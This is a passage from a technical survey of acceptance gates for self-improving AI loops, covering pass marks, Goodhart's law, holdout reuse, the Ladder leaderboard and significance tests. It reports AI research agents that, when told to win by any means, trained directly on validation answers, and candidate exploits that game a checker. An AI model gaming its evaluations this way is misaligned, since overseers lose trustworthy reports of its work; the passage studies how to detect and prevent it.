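where *v* is the reward from one more draw. At this threshold, the average amount by which another draw exceeds τ, counting draws below it as zero, just covers the cost. In the example above, one more candidate exceeds the 10% mark by an average of 0.31 points. Half of that is luck, so a 10% mark is the right one if another candidate costs as much as 0.15 points of true accuracy are worth.

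In practice, the distribution is unknown, so Kalayci and colleagues' method estimates the threshold as it goes. When used to choose among a model's responses to a prompt, the method did as well as picking the best of a fixed number, while generating 15% to 35% fewer responses on average. These results show that a threshold can reduce the number of responses needed, but they don't show whether it protects against scoring errors, because the paper treats the reward as the true measure of a response's quality.

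### Very high pass marks

Raising the pass mark raises the average score of the candidates that pass, but it can lower their true accuracy. The table adds the one-in-1,000 exploit to the normally distributed candidates above. The exploit scores 100%, but its true accuracy averages 70%.

| Pass mark | Pass rate | Share of accepted candidates that are exploits | Average true accuracy of accepted candidates |
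|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10.9% | 1% | 75.5% |
| 85% | 1.1% | 9% | 77.8% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 50% | 75.5% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95% | 70.7% |

Raising the pass mark at first increases true accuracy because it removes weaker candidates. At still higher marks, genuine candidates become so rare that most of those that pass are exploits, and nearly all the benefit of selection disappears. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it.

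The harm depends on how often extreme errors occur. In a normal distribution, values quickly become rarer as they get more extreme. Of those at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are five or more above it. A very high score is therefore more likely to combine good quality with good luck than to come from an enormous amount of either. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, extreme values are much more common, and one huge error may be the most likely explanation for a very high score.

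Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two results about a gate that accepts any score of at least *t*. They write the score as true quality *V* plus an independent error *X*. If the error has a heavy tail and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, the average quality of accepted candidates, E[*V* | *X* + *V* ≥ *t*], approaches the unfiltered average as *t* rises. If the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of accepted candidates grows without limit as *t* rises.

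El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find an intermediate case. When quality lies between 0 and 1 and errors follow an exponential distribution, stricter selection improves quality up to a point and then makes no difference. If errors follow a power law, which has a heavier tail, quality rises and then falls back to its level without selection. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a similar progression, in which selection goes from useless to harmful as tails get heavier.

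El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rule of thumb for how strict selection can safely be. If ρ is the correlation between score and quality, accepting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about half of all candidates, and with 0.99 it is the top 14%. The rule is far too cautious for ordinary sampling noise. In the example with equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 and the limit is 100%, which would rule out any selection, yet a mark that 10% of candidates pass raises true accuracy by 5.7 points. Even heavy-tailed errors can be harmless at practical pass rates. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave quality and error power-law tails, with the error much smaller, selection did harm only when they kept fewer than about one candidate in four million.

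On right-or-wrong tasks, the number of correct answers has a narrow, roughly normal spread, so sampling noise isn't heavy-tailed. Large, rare errors are more likely to come from bugs in the checker, leaked answers or measures without a ceiling, such as a program's speed. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, which rate the quality of text. The scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked approximately normal, while the results for random text were less clear. They caution that this only suggests the errors themselves are light-tailed.

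Light-tailed errors may not be enough if they depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which average candidates have noisy scores but very good and very bad ones have exact scores. An extreme score then almost always belongs to an average candidate with a large error, so an extreme pass mark does not improve true quality. They suspect that such a dependence explains why other researchers saw true quality fall when they optimised hard against small reward models.

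Selection can even give worse results than no selection. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors are most common among the worst candidates, so raising the threshold pushes quality towards its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a similar problem in a content recommender whose evaluation underestimated how addictive its content was. The evaluation's scores had a correlation of 0.8 with true value, but of 100,000 versions, the one with the highest score had a true value of 986, while the best had 56,539.

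Rejecting suspiciously high scores may help. In the table, rejecting anything above 95% would remove every exploit and very few honest candidates. Ganesan's system similarly sends unusually large gains to a human. A contributor to the discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* notes that anyone who knows the distributions of quality and error can calculate the best percentile to choose. However, small mistakes about those distributions can change the answer a lot.

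Harms that the score doesn't measure are another reason for a moderate mark. *When to use quantilization* weighs the extra gain from stricter selection against a possible hidden loss that grows as 1/*q*, where *q* is the pass rate. Suppose the hidden harm averages 0.1 points per submitted candidate, in units of accuracy. With the normal candidates above and no exploits, a 10% pass rate gains 5.7 points of true accuracy and risks at most 1 point of hidden harm per accepted candidate. A 1% pass rate gains 8.6 points but risks up to 10, so in the worst case the loop ends up worse off than if it had accepted nothing.

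### What the gate costs

With a pass rate of *p*, a gate takes an average of 1/*p* submissions to accept one candidate. At the original pass rate of 11.8%, that is about 8.5 candidates and 850 held-out answers. Some acceptances are false, so it takes about 14 candidates to accept one that is truly good. The wait also varies a lot, and about one run in twelve would have no acceptances in its first 20 submissions.

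The gate also rejects good candidates. At a pass mark of 78%, it rejects 27 of every 100 candidates with a true accuracy of 80%. Raising the mark to 82% would make nearly nine in ten accepted candidates good, but the gate would then reject almost two thirds of the good candidates and accept about one in 25 submissions.

A fixed mark also ignores differences above it. If a candidate with a true accuracy of 80% passes first, a loop that stops there never tests the next one, which might have reached 90%. With the normal candidates above, the first to pass a 10% mark has an average true accuracy 2.4 points below that of the best of 100, but finding it takes a tenth as many candidates.

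A loop that continues after its first acceptance can end up with a worse instruction, because the fixed-mark rule replaces the incumbent with any finalist that passes. If the proposer keeps producing the original mix of candidates, 38% of later acceptances will have a true accuracy of 70%, so the loop may well swap an 80% instruction for a 70% one. Stopping at the first acceptance avoids this. Requiring later candidates to beat the incumbent would also make such swaps less likely, but the pass mark would then change with the results, and an incumbent's lucky score could again block real improvements.

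## Limiting what the loop learns from the held-out data

When a gate reuses the same 100 tasks, each pass or fail result leaks some information about them to the proposer. The proposer never sees the tasks, but over many rounds it can learn which changes happen to suit them and build those changes into later candidates. Those candidates are then no longer independent of the held-out set, so pass probabilities calculated for fresh tasks do not apply to them.

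### Climbing a leaderboard without learning anything

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how far this can go. They studied machine-learning competitions like those on the website Kaggle, where contestants submit answers for a hidden test set and a public leaderboard shows their scores. When the hidden answers are yes or no, a contestant can climb the leaderboard without a model:

1. Submit many lists of random answers.
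2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each item, take the majority answer among the kept lists, and submit the result.

Each kept list is, by luck, slightly better than chance on these items, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. On 100 items, submitting 25 random lists gives a final score of about 61%, and submitting 100 gives about 71%. Accuracy on new items is still 50%. With *k* submissions and *n* items, the false gain grows roughly as √(*k*/*n*).

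The same thing can happen without any intent to cheat. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 features, all of them random noise. The analyst looked for features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set, although no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new data. A loop that tests small edits one at a time on held-out tasks, then merges those that seemed to help, follows much the same procedure.

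### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy was a leaderboard that gives fewer answers. Their Ladder mechanism remembers the best score so far and uses a step size η, which the organiser sets in advance. For each submission, it does the following:

1. It computes the score on the hidden answers.
2. If the score beats the best so far by more than η, it announces the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, and remembers it as the best.
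3. Otherwise, it announces the old best score again.

With a step of 2 points and a best score of 70, a submission that scores 71.5 gets the answer "70", and so does one that scores 40. A submission that scores 72.6 gets "72". The best score so far acts as a pass mark that a submission must beat by a margin, and the margin limits how often the contestant learns anything. Scores can't exceed 100%, so with a 2-point step a new best score can be announced about 50 times at most, however many submissions there are.

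With *k* submissions and *n* test examples, the worst-case error of the Ladder's announced best score grows as the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*. On a large test set, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions can multiply an ordinary leaderboard's error by ten, but it raises the Ladder's error bound by less than 30%. Blum and Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than √(log(*k*)/*n*), even if contestants fix all their submissions in advance.

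A good step size is hard to choose before a competition, so *The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions* adds a version that sets its own. It requires an improvement of more than one standard error of the paired difference between the new submission and the previous best, which corresponds to a significance level of about 15%. The paper tests this version against the random-answer attack with 4,000 hidden labels, adapting the attack to use only submissions that raised the best score. The ordinary leaderboard became badly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected by chance for the best of *k* random submissions.

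They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The Ladder's ranking was nearly the same as Kaggle's, with only small swaps in the top ten. Because contestants had hardly overfitted the Kaggle leaderboard, the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm, but the evidence that it helps comes from the simulated attack.

A modified attack can still beat the Ladder. The original attack soon stops getting feedback because its random submissions stop setting records. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, pointed out that a contestant who already knows some of the answers can avoid this. The contestant gets known items wrong at first and corrects a few more each time, so that submission after submission can look like an improvement and receive a score.

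Hardt's defence adds random noise to both the comparison and the reported score. In simulations, noise three times as large as the score's standard error removed most of the bias. Noise of that size is about 2.4 points of accuracy with 4,000 items, but it would be about 15 points with 100 tasks, enough to hide most real improvements.

### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a different mechanism, Thresholdout, which makes use of the score a candidate already has on data the analyst can see. In an optimisation loop, this would be the search score. Thresholdout compares it with the held-out score:

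- If the two differ by less than a threshold, it returns the search score. The analyst learns only that the scores roughly agree.
- If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with some noise added, and deducts one from a budget. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The threshold is also slightly noisy. With a threshold of 4 points, a candidate that scores 78 on search tasks and 76 on held-out tasks will usually get the answer 78, which uses none of the budget. A candidate that scores 85 and 74 gets an answer near 74, which uses one unit. The budget therefore mainly limits the number of answers that reveal a discrepancy between the two scores. An analyst who rarely overfits can ask a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set.

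In the simulation with pure noise, Thresholdout prevented the false accuracy of 63%. When Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the features a real connection to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. The reported accuracy could be off by as much as the threshold, which was 4 percentage points. Dwork and colleagues also used looser settings than the proof requires.

A loop that ranks candidates before the gate could use up the budget quickly. The best of 20 equally good candidates on 100 search tasks has a search score about 8.6 points too high, so for most finalists the gap between the search and held-out scores would exceed a 4-point threshold. Thresholdout suits loops whose search set is large enough to keep this gap below the threshold most of the time.

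### Counting the possible histories

Yes-or-no answers reveal little about the held-out data because they allow few different sequences of answers. Suppose a loop submits up to *T* candidates and tells the proposer only whether each one passed. With the random seeds fixed, each new candidate depends only on the answers so far. Before looking at the held-out data, a designer could in principle work through all possible sequences of answers and list every candidate the loop might submit.

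For any one candidate on that list, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, limits how often the score is badly wrong. The chance that a score on *n* random items is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2*n*ε²). If the list has *N* candidates, the chance that any of them is off by more than ε is at most *N* times as large, a step known as a union bound. Setting the total to δ and solving for ε gives

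ε = √( ln(2*N*/δ) / (2*n*) ).

Because *N* is inside a logarithm, a much longer list makes the error only slightly larger.

A loop that has a fixed pass mark and stops at the first pass has the shortest list. Every answer before that is "fail", so each submission has only one possible history, and the list has *T* candidates. The held-out data are as reliable as if the proposer had written all *T* candidates in advance. Dwork and colleagues analysed a more general version, SparseValidate, which answers up to *m* yes-or-no questions and stops after *B* answers of "yes". If every question fixed in advance has a probability of at most β of getting a "yes", a question chosen in response to earlier answers has a probability of at most *m*^*B* × β.

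The table applies the error formula to 50 submissions and 5,000 held-out items. With 95% probability, no candidate's score is off by more than the amount shown.

| What the proposer learns about each submission | Largest error, in points |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail, and the loop stops at the first pass | 2.8 |
| Pass or fail, with at most seven passes | 4.7 |
| Pass or fail, with any number of passes | 6.2 |
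| The score, rounded to a whole point | 15.2 |
| The exact score | 20.5 |

These limits hold for any proposer, but real errors are usually much smaller. With a held-out set of only 100 tasks, each limit would be about seven times as large, so even the one in the first row would allow an error of nearly 20 points.

The second row comes from Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. They use a one-bit version of the Ladder, which says only whether a candidate beats the best so far. The first candidate always does, because there is nothing to beat. The candidate at the *j*-th improvement depends only on which of the later submissions were improvements, so the number of possibilities is

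*N*ⱼ = C(*T* − 1, *j* − 1),

the number of ways to choose *j* − 1 positions out of *T* − 1. Bertran and colleagues allow 50 submissions and seven improvements, and divide the 5% chance of error equally among the seven, which makes δ about 0.7% for each.

| Improvement | Possible histories | Error limit with 5,000 items, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 |
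| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

Allowing for fourteen million possible histories only doubles the error. For tasks marked right or wrong, a sharper inequality gives narrower bounds when accuracy is high. An image classifier that scored 94% at its seventh improvement had a true accuracy between 2.5 points below that score and 2.0 points above it, with the same overall confidence. The designer must fix the limits on submissions and improvements before the run, because choosing them afterwards to make the error look small would invalidate the calculation.

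Under this one-bit rule, every "yes" still raises the pass mark to the new incumbent's held-out score, so the rule is greedy acceptance with the score hidden from the proposer. The calculation limits how misleading the incumbent's score can be, but within that limit the loop is still more likely to accept candidates that scored well by luck, and lock-in can still occur.

### Research agents with one-bit feedback

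Bertran and colleagues tested the idea on AI research agents running the language model Claude Opus. Each agent edited a training script, trained a model, asked for feedback from a validation set and tried again. Another set of the same size served as an audit set. The eight tasks ranged from predicting income with census data to training a small language model.

| Task | Validation items | Strategies reproduced from 32 tokens | Validation items in the overfitting test |
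|---|---|---|---|
| Income from census data | 50,000 | 4 of 4 | 5,000 |
| Synthetic gene data | 20,000 | 4 of 4 | 1,000 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 20,000 | 4 of 4 | 5,000 |
| Images, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 5,000 | 7 of 8 | 200 |
| Images, 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 25,000 | 5 of 7 | 500 |
| Image generation | 5,000 | 5 of 5 | 5,000 |
| Reward model for chatbot answers | 5,000 | 4 of 4 | 5,000 |
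| Language modelling | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 | 5 million tokens |

With numerical feedback, the agents worked for up to several hundred rounds, and their validation scores stayed close to their audit scores on all eight tasks. Bertran and colleagues then repeated the runs with one-bit feedback, three times per task. On all eight tasks, these agents' audit scores matched or slightly beat those of the agents given numerical feedback. On the five classification tasks, validation and audit accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points, well within the calculated limits.

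In this comparison, withholding the numbers didn't make the agents perform worse, probably because they were choosing between quite different strategies, whose effects were large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer. The comparison can't show that one-bit feedback prevents overfitting, though, because the agents with numerical feedback didn't overfit either.

The large validation sets probably mattered more than the kind of feedback. Hu and Tang's proposer also learned little about the selection items, yet with only 16 of them the final scores were far too high. Restricting feedback limits what a proposer can learn, but choosing the highest score on a small set still favours lucky candidates.

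In another experiment, Bertran and colleagues measured how much the agents' strategies depended on the validation set. Each time a numerical-feedback run improved, a second agent summarised the strategy in at most 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words. A fresh agent then rebuilt the model from this summary and the training data alone. In 38 of 41 cases, its validation result came within 5% of the original. One language-modelling strategy with about 30 unusual settings still worked when compressed to 16 tokens, but not to eight. Without a summary, fresh agents only reached about the level of the first round, so the summaries did carry useful information. But 32 tokens can hold little about the quirks of thousands of validation items.

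Bertran and colleagues also deliberately made agents overfit. They told the agents to maximise validation accuracy by any means and gave them the validation examples with the answers. They also used smaller validation sets for several tasks and added wrong labels for two. For 38 of 102 improvements, the validation result was more than 10% better than the audit result. The agents had trained their models directly on the validation data, for example by mixing it into the training set or fine-tuning on it at the end.

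Fresh agents with 128-token summaries failed to reproduce the validation result in all 38 of these cases, and in 6 of the other 64. Rebuilding a winning candidate from a short summary could therefore serve as a check for overfitting, with a false-alarm rate of about 9% in this test. The overfitting here was blatant, though, so the test doesn't show whether the check would catch subtler overfitting.

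### Keeping the data out of the agent's reach

The software around the agents enforced the restrictions in the ordinary runs. The validation files were not in the agents' workspace, and a separate evaluation program returned a score or one bit. Enforcing the restrictions this way is safer than telling agents not to look, because agents that had access to the answers trained on them. It doesn't help if the underlying language model saw the validation data during training. Bertran and colleagues banned pretrained image models on ImageNet for a related reason, but note that newly collected data would be a better test.

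Poor evaluation can also hold back an agent that isn't exploiting it. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that enter past Kaggle competitions. Choosing each run's final submission by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of medal-winning runs by 9 to 13 percentage points. This gap overstates what better selection could achieve, because the same test score would be used both to choose the submission and to decide whether it won a medal.

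A later system, which Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) describe in *AIRA2*, changed how the agents' work is evaluated. It divides the labelled data once, at random, and uses the same division for every candidate:

- 80% is training data, which the agents can see in full.
- 10% is search data. The agents see a candidate's score on it but never the answers.
- 10% is validation data, which the system uses only to choose the final submission after the search ends.

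A separate container runs each candidate and computes its scores, so the agents can't report their own. Reserving 20% of the labelled data leaves less for training, because no candidate trains on the reserved data, even at the end.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested AIRA2 on 30 competitions. They measured its percentile rank, which is its simulated position on the human leaderboard, where 100 is first place. They also ran it without the new evaluation, so agents split the data themselves and reported their own scores.

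| Version | Percentile rank after 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| With the new evaluation | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without it | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The differences in this table are 15.0 and 19.7 points, but the paper's text gives the contribution as 13.0 and 18.4. The effect is large either way, and only the version with the new evaluation kept improving after the first day. The comparison removes the fixed division, the hidden answers and the outside evaluation together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

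In a second comparison, choosing the final submission by its search score worked almost as well as choosing it by its score on separate, untouched validation data. If the agents had been fitting quirks of the search data, submissions chosen by search score should have got worse on the test over time, but they kept improving. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the apparent overfitting in earlier work was evaluation noise. Some candidates had been scored on easy data splits, and some had bugs in their scoring code, including one that produced perfect validation scores on any split.

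This explanation is consistent with how selection by score works, since scoring all candidates on the same split means they share much of the error that would otherwise differ between them. But noise and overfitting partly overlap as explanations, because a loop that keeps the highest of many noisy scores is fitting the noise. In practice, fixing the split and moving the scoring outside the agent should come before considering how many bits each answer reveals. Hambardzumyan and colleagues add that true overfitting may still appear as agents receive more computing power.

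Bespoke Labs builds a similar separation into AutoResearchExam, a benchmark of 29 machine-learning research tasks. Agents spend 24 hours improving a validation score, while a hidden test measures how quickly they make real progress.

### What a rejection log gives away

A loop may hide its held-out data but still give the proposer a log of why the gate rejected earlier candidates. The log stops the proposer from repeating failed ideas, but it can also undo the protection of a yes-or-no gate, because the proposer learns any details about the held-out data that the log contains.

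With 100 held-out tasks, a pass or fail from the gate carries at most one bit of information. An exact score has 101 possible values, so it can carry up to about 6.7 bits. A list of the tasks that a candidate failed can carry up to 100 bits. If the tasks are yes-or-no questions and the proposer knows what the candidate answered, one such list reveals every correct answer. Even problem identifiers without any text, which Zhang and Li's system reports, let a proposer combine edits that happen to fix different problems.

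A written explanation can leak even more information about the held-out data. If a language model reads the failed held-out tasks and reports that the candidate "mishandles refunds on partly shipped orders", the proposer can target exactly those tasks with the next candidate. The held-out set then becomes feedback data, even though the proposer has never read it.

A log that lists only rejected candidates, as a rejected-edit buffer like SKILLOPT's might, does not weaken the calculated limits, because the counting argument already allows for a proposer that remembers every answer. But those limits are useful only when the held-out set is large and the submissions are few, as Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) demonstrated in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*. They attacked a Ladder leaderboard with about 40 hidden items, using 1,000 features unrelated to the outcome.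 The attacker submitted one model per feature, kept the feature from the last submission that improved the score, tried each remaining feature alongside it, and so on.

An attacker made nearly 10,000 submissions over ten rounds and brought the model's leaderboard error down to about 0.4, on a scale where guessing the average gives 1. The model's expected error on new data was still about 1. The attacker only needed to know when the best score had changed, and an ordinary log of accepted and rejected edits contains the same information. Chaibub Neto and colleagues' remedy was to make the announced scores less precise by averaging over random resamples of the hidden items.

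A designer can keep most of the benefit of a log by taking its explanations from data outside the held-out set. When the gate rejects a candidate, the loop can run that candidate on feedback tasks and show the proposer those failures. The detailed held-out results can go into a file that the proposer can't read. But an engineer who studies that file and then rewrites the proposer's instructions passes on held-out information that isn't included in a count of the gate's yes-or-no answers.

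## Setting the pass mark and the test behind it

The right pass mark depends on how noisy the scores are. In the instruction-rewriting loop with 100 held-out tasks, a required gain of 5 points is slightly more than one standard error, so a candidate no better than the incumbent meets it about one time in seven. With 400 tasks, only about one such candidate in 70 meets the same requirement.

### A required score or a required gain

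A fixed pass mark is the simplest rule, because the loop only has to score the candidate. If the mark is meant to guarantee a level of quality, it has to be higher than that level. For example, if an agent must get 75% of its tasks right and the mark is 75 out of 100, a candidate with a true accuracy of 74% still passes about 45% of the time. To keep the pass rate below 5% for candidates at or below 75%, the designer adds about 1.65 standard errors, which raises the mark to 83. A candidate with a true accuracy of 80% then passes only about a quarter of the time. With 400 tasks, the mark falls to 78.75% (315 correct), and the same candidate passes about three quarters of the time. Neither mark guarantees that the candidate is better than the incumbent.

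A margin over the incumbent requires scores for both versions, preferably on the same tasks. Designers use margins to exclude gains that are too small to be worth a change and gains that are due to luck. The margin needed for the first purpose depends on the application, and the margin needed for the second depends on the number of tasks. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* treats these separately. Its rule takes a lower confidence bound on the gain and subtracts the largest plausible error of the automatic evaluator, estimated from separate calibration samples. The result must reach the smallest worthwhile gain, which the designer chooses before seeing any results. A candidate can therefore score well and still fail because the evaluator is unreliable.

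### Counting wins and losses

The McNemar test uses only the tasks that either the candidate or the incumbent gets right, but not both, because the other tasks don't help to tell them apart. A *win* is a task that only the candidate gets right, and a *loss* is one that only the incumbent gets right. If the two versions are equally good, each of these tasks is as likely to be a win as a loss, like a fair coin flip. The test's *p-value* is the chance of getting at least this many wins from that many flips. The gate accepts the candidate if the p-value is below a level set in advance, often 5%.

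A candidate that solves five more tasks than the incumbent might have five wins and no losses, or 25 wins and 20 losses. Greedy acceptance accepts both, but their p-values are 3% and 28%. Five wins without a loss is the smallest record that passes at the 5% level.

The test requires a right-or-wrong result for every task. A candidate that is no better than the incumbent passes at most 5% of the time, provided the loop did not use these tasks to choose that candidate.

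Wang and colleagues adapt this test in SAGE, their gate for edits to an agent's skill document. They give losses extra weight because an accepted edit that breaks solved tasks stays in the document. If a loss counts λ times as much as a win, the gate requires evidence that the candidate wins more than λ/(1 + λ) of the differing tasks, instead of more than half. When losses count double, eight wins and no losses still pass, with a p-value of 3.9%, but 15 wins and 5 losses fail, with a p-value of 30%.

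### Resampling the tasks

Many scores are not simply right or wrong. A *paired bootstrap* works for any score that the loop can recompute on a different set of tasks:

1. Draw as many tasks as the set contains, with replacement, keeping the candidate's and the incumbent's results on each task together.
2. Calculate the candidate's gain on this sample.
3. Repeat this about 2,000 times and take the fifth percentile of the gains as a lower bound.

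*Recursive Code Evolution for Task-Oriented Semantic Communications* (Gong, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses this test in a loop that rewrites a program for sending images over a radio channel. The score combines classification accuracy with transmission and computing costs. A candidate passes if its measured gain is more than 0.005 and the lower bound is above zero. In the main run, the gate accepted a revision in eight of ten generations, and accuracy on withheld images rose from 67.2% to 74.3%. All the search methods in the study used this gate, so the results can't show how much the gate contributed.

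The bootstrap only accounts for variation between the resampled tasks. Gong and colleagues trained each candidate three times, but every resample reuses the same three runs, so the lower bound doesn't reflect random variation in training. They checked for this variation by retraining the final program with new random seeds, and its score barely changed, from 0.785 to 0.784.

The bootstrap also becomes unreliable with few tasks. Suppose a candidate has three wins and no losses on 16 tasks. Only 3.6% of resamples contain none of the wins, so the lower bound is above zero and the candidate passes. The McNemar p-value for the same results is 12.5%.

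### Betting on each task

The tests described so far require the designer to fix the number of tasks in advance. A loop that calculated a p-value after every task and stopped as soon as it fell below 5% would accept far more than 5% of worthless candidates. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) avoids this problem with a *betting test*, which allows the loop to stop at any point.

The test starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets half of it on each differing task. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. The gate accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

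If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are at best fair, so the average wealth can't exceed 1 no matter when the betting stops. If more than one such candidate in 20 reached a wealth of 20, the average would be above 1. Requiring a wealth of 20 for acceptance therefore keeps the chance of a false acceptance to at most 5%. To keep that chance to at most α, the required wealth is 1/α, a result known as Ville's inequality.

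Eight straight wins are enough to pass, because 1.5⁸ is 25.6, which is above the threshold of 20. After 15 wins and 5 losses, the wealth is 1.5¹⁵ × 0.5⁵ = 13.7, so the candidate fails unless its wealth reached 20 earlier. After 20 wins and 6 losses, the wealth is 52 and the candidate passes. The table compares the tests at the 5% level.

| Wins and losses | McNemar p-value | p-value if losses count double | Final wealth in PACE |
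|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | 36% | 74% | 0.9 |
| 8 and 0 | 0.4% | 3.9% | 25.6 |
| 15 and 5 | 2.1% | 30% | 13.7 |
| 20 and 6 | 0.5% | 19% | 52 |

Because PACE allows early stopping, it is stricter than McNemar's test on a record such as 15 wins and 5 losses. To pass PACE, a candidate needs at least eight more wins than losses, which is a lead of 8 percentage points on 100 tasks, 20 points on 40 tasks and 50 points on 16 tasks.

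### One candidate or a whole run

PACE's guarantee applies to each candidate, not to the whole run, so false acceptances can still add up. SAGE has the same limitation. Hu and Tang point out that even the guarantee for one candidate fails if the loop reuses its items across rounds or picks the best of several candidates before testing.

A designer can limit the chance of any false acceptance in the run by dividing a total error allowance among the candidates. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* gives an example with a total of 5%, one main measure and two protected ones. The first candidate uses about 0.5% for each of six confidence bounds, or 3% in all, which leaves 2% for all later candidates combined. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, describes a similar gate based on the earlier Statistical Gödel Machine, which limits errors over the whole run because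 it can't reverse an accepted edit.

Limiting the chance of any false acceptance to 5% across the whole run makes later improvements much harder to accept. If each candidate's share of that 5% is inversely proportional to the square of its position in the run, the first candidate would need nine straight wins under PACE's betting rule and the tenth would need 20. Sengupta left the gate out of the live experiments on software tasks because it took too long to run. Shawn tried a related correction, which limits the share of acceptances that are false. At a strict level of 1%, it missed a 57-point improvement.

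### Choosing on one half and confirming on the other

*Select-then-confirm* splits the held-out set in two. The loop picks the winner on one half and checks it on the other, so the winner's luck on the items used to pick it doesn't count in its favour. Hu and Tang's version accepts the winner if it also beats the incumbent on the second half.

The second half gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's gain if its items are fresh, but halving the items makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large. If any gain on the second half is enough to pass, a candidate equal to the incumbent will pass almost half the time, ignoring ties. A McNemar test on the second half would be stricter but needs more items. The second half also gradually loses its independence if the loop reuses both halves in later rounds.

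### A threshold based on earlier candidates

The thresholds so far don't depend on how good the proposer usually is. A measured gain of 5 points is more believable from a proposer whose edits usually help than from one whose edits usually do harm. Let μ be the average true gain of the proposer's candidates, *s* the standard deviation of those true gains, and *e* the standard error of a measured gain. If the gains and errors are roughly normal and the errors independent, the expected true gain of a candidate is

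μ + (*s*²/(*s*² + *e*²)) × (measured gain − μ).

Hu and Tang accept a candidate if this expected gain is positive, which means that the measured gain must exceed

−μ*e*²/*s*².

Suppose candidates make the agent 2 points worse on average (μ = −2), with *s* = 2 and *e* = 4. The threshold is 2 × 16/4 = 8 points. A candidate with a measured gain of 5 points has an expected true gain of −2 + 0.2 × 7 = −0.6 points, so the loop should reject it. Greedy acceptance would accept about a third of all candidates, and those accepted would make the agent about 1 point worse on average.

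When the proposer is this weak, measuring more accurately helps much more than choosing a better threshold. With the 8-point threshold, about one candidate in 80 passes, and those that pass have an average true gain of 0.3 points. Using four times as many tasks would halve *e* and lower the threshold to 2 points. About one candidate in 13 would then pass, with an average true gain of 0.6 points, so the expected gain per candidate tested would be about 13 times as high.

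The formula gives a threshold of zero, the same as greedy acceptance, only when candidates are neither better nor worse than the incumbent on average. If they are usually better, the threshold is negative, and it may be best to accept a candidate that scored slightly lower than the incumbent.

Hu and Tang took μ and *s* from pilot runs in which they scored every candidate on a large set. For later rewrites by the smaller model on TREC, their question-sorting task, μ was −9.4 points and *s* was 7.1. If the variance of the measured gain is 0.1 per item, these values give a threshold of about 12 points with 16 selection items but less than 1 point with 256.

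Estimates from the loop's own history were less reliable. In an early test, the estimate of *s* fell to zero and the loop accepted candidates that had scored worse than the incumbent. The loop's gain peaked at 18.4 points and ended at 5.8. Hu and Tang then added a rule that the measured gain must also be positive.

### The case for a threshold of zero

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* that acceptance is a decision rather than a hypothesis test. Their system improves a customer-service agent by editing its rules and training its weights, and it accepts any new version that scores higher than the current one. They guard against noise by measuring often enough to keep serious errors rare, rather than by raising the threshold. Each version attempts 200 validation tasks eight times, which reduces the standard deviation of the difference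 between two versions' scores to about 1.2 points. If the gate rejects a set of rule edits, the system gets one more try. The table shows how often edits pass under their noise model.

| True change in score, in points | Accepted in one attempt | Accepted in one or two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 10% | 19% |
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| +0.5 | 67% | 89% |
| +1 | 81% | 96% |
| +2 | 96% | 99.8% |

A test at the 5% significance level would reject most real gains of 1 point at this level of noise. But with a threshold of zero, the gate accepts a change with no effect half the time, or three quarters of the time if the second try is counted. Such changes do little direct harm, though they add useless rules.

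Hu and Tang's formula suggests that a zero threshold suits a system whose candidates are already good enough when they reach the gate. Zhang and colleagues screen their rule edits before the gate. One check reruns the relevant tasks six times under both versions and keeps a group of edits only if it brings at least four more successes. In simulations, this check kept 31% of groups with no effect, 81% of groups that halved the failure rate on half of the failed tasks, and 0.1% of groups that halved the success rate on half of the tasks the agent could already do. All eight updates that passed the final gates also raised the agent's average success on separate benchmark tasks. The gains on the validation and benchmark tasks differed by at most 2.1 points.

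### Results over whole runs

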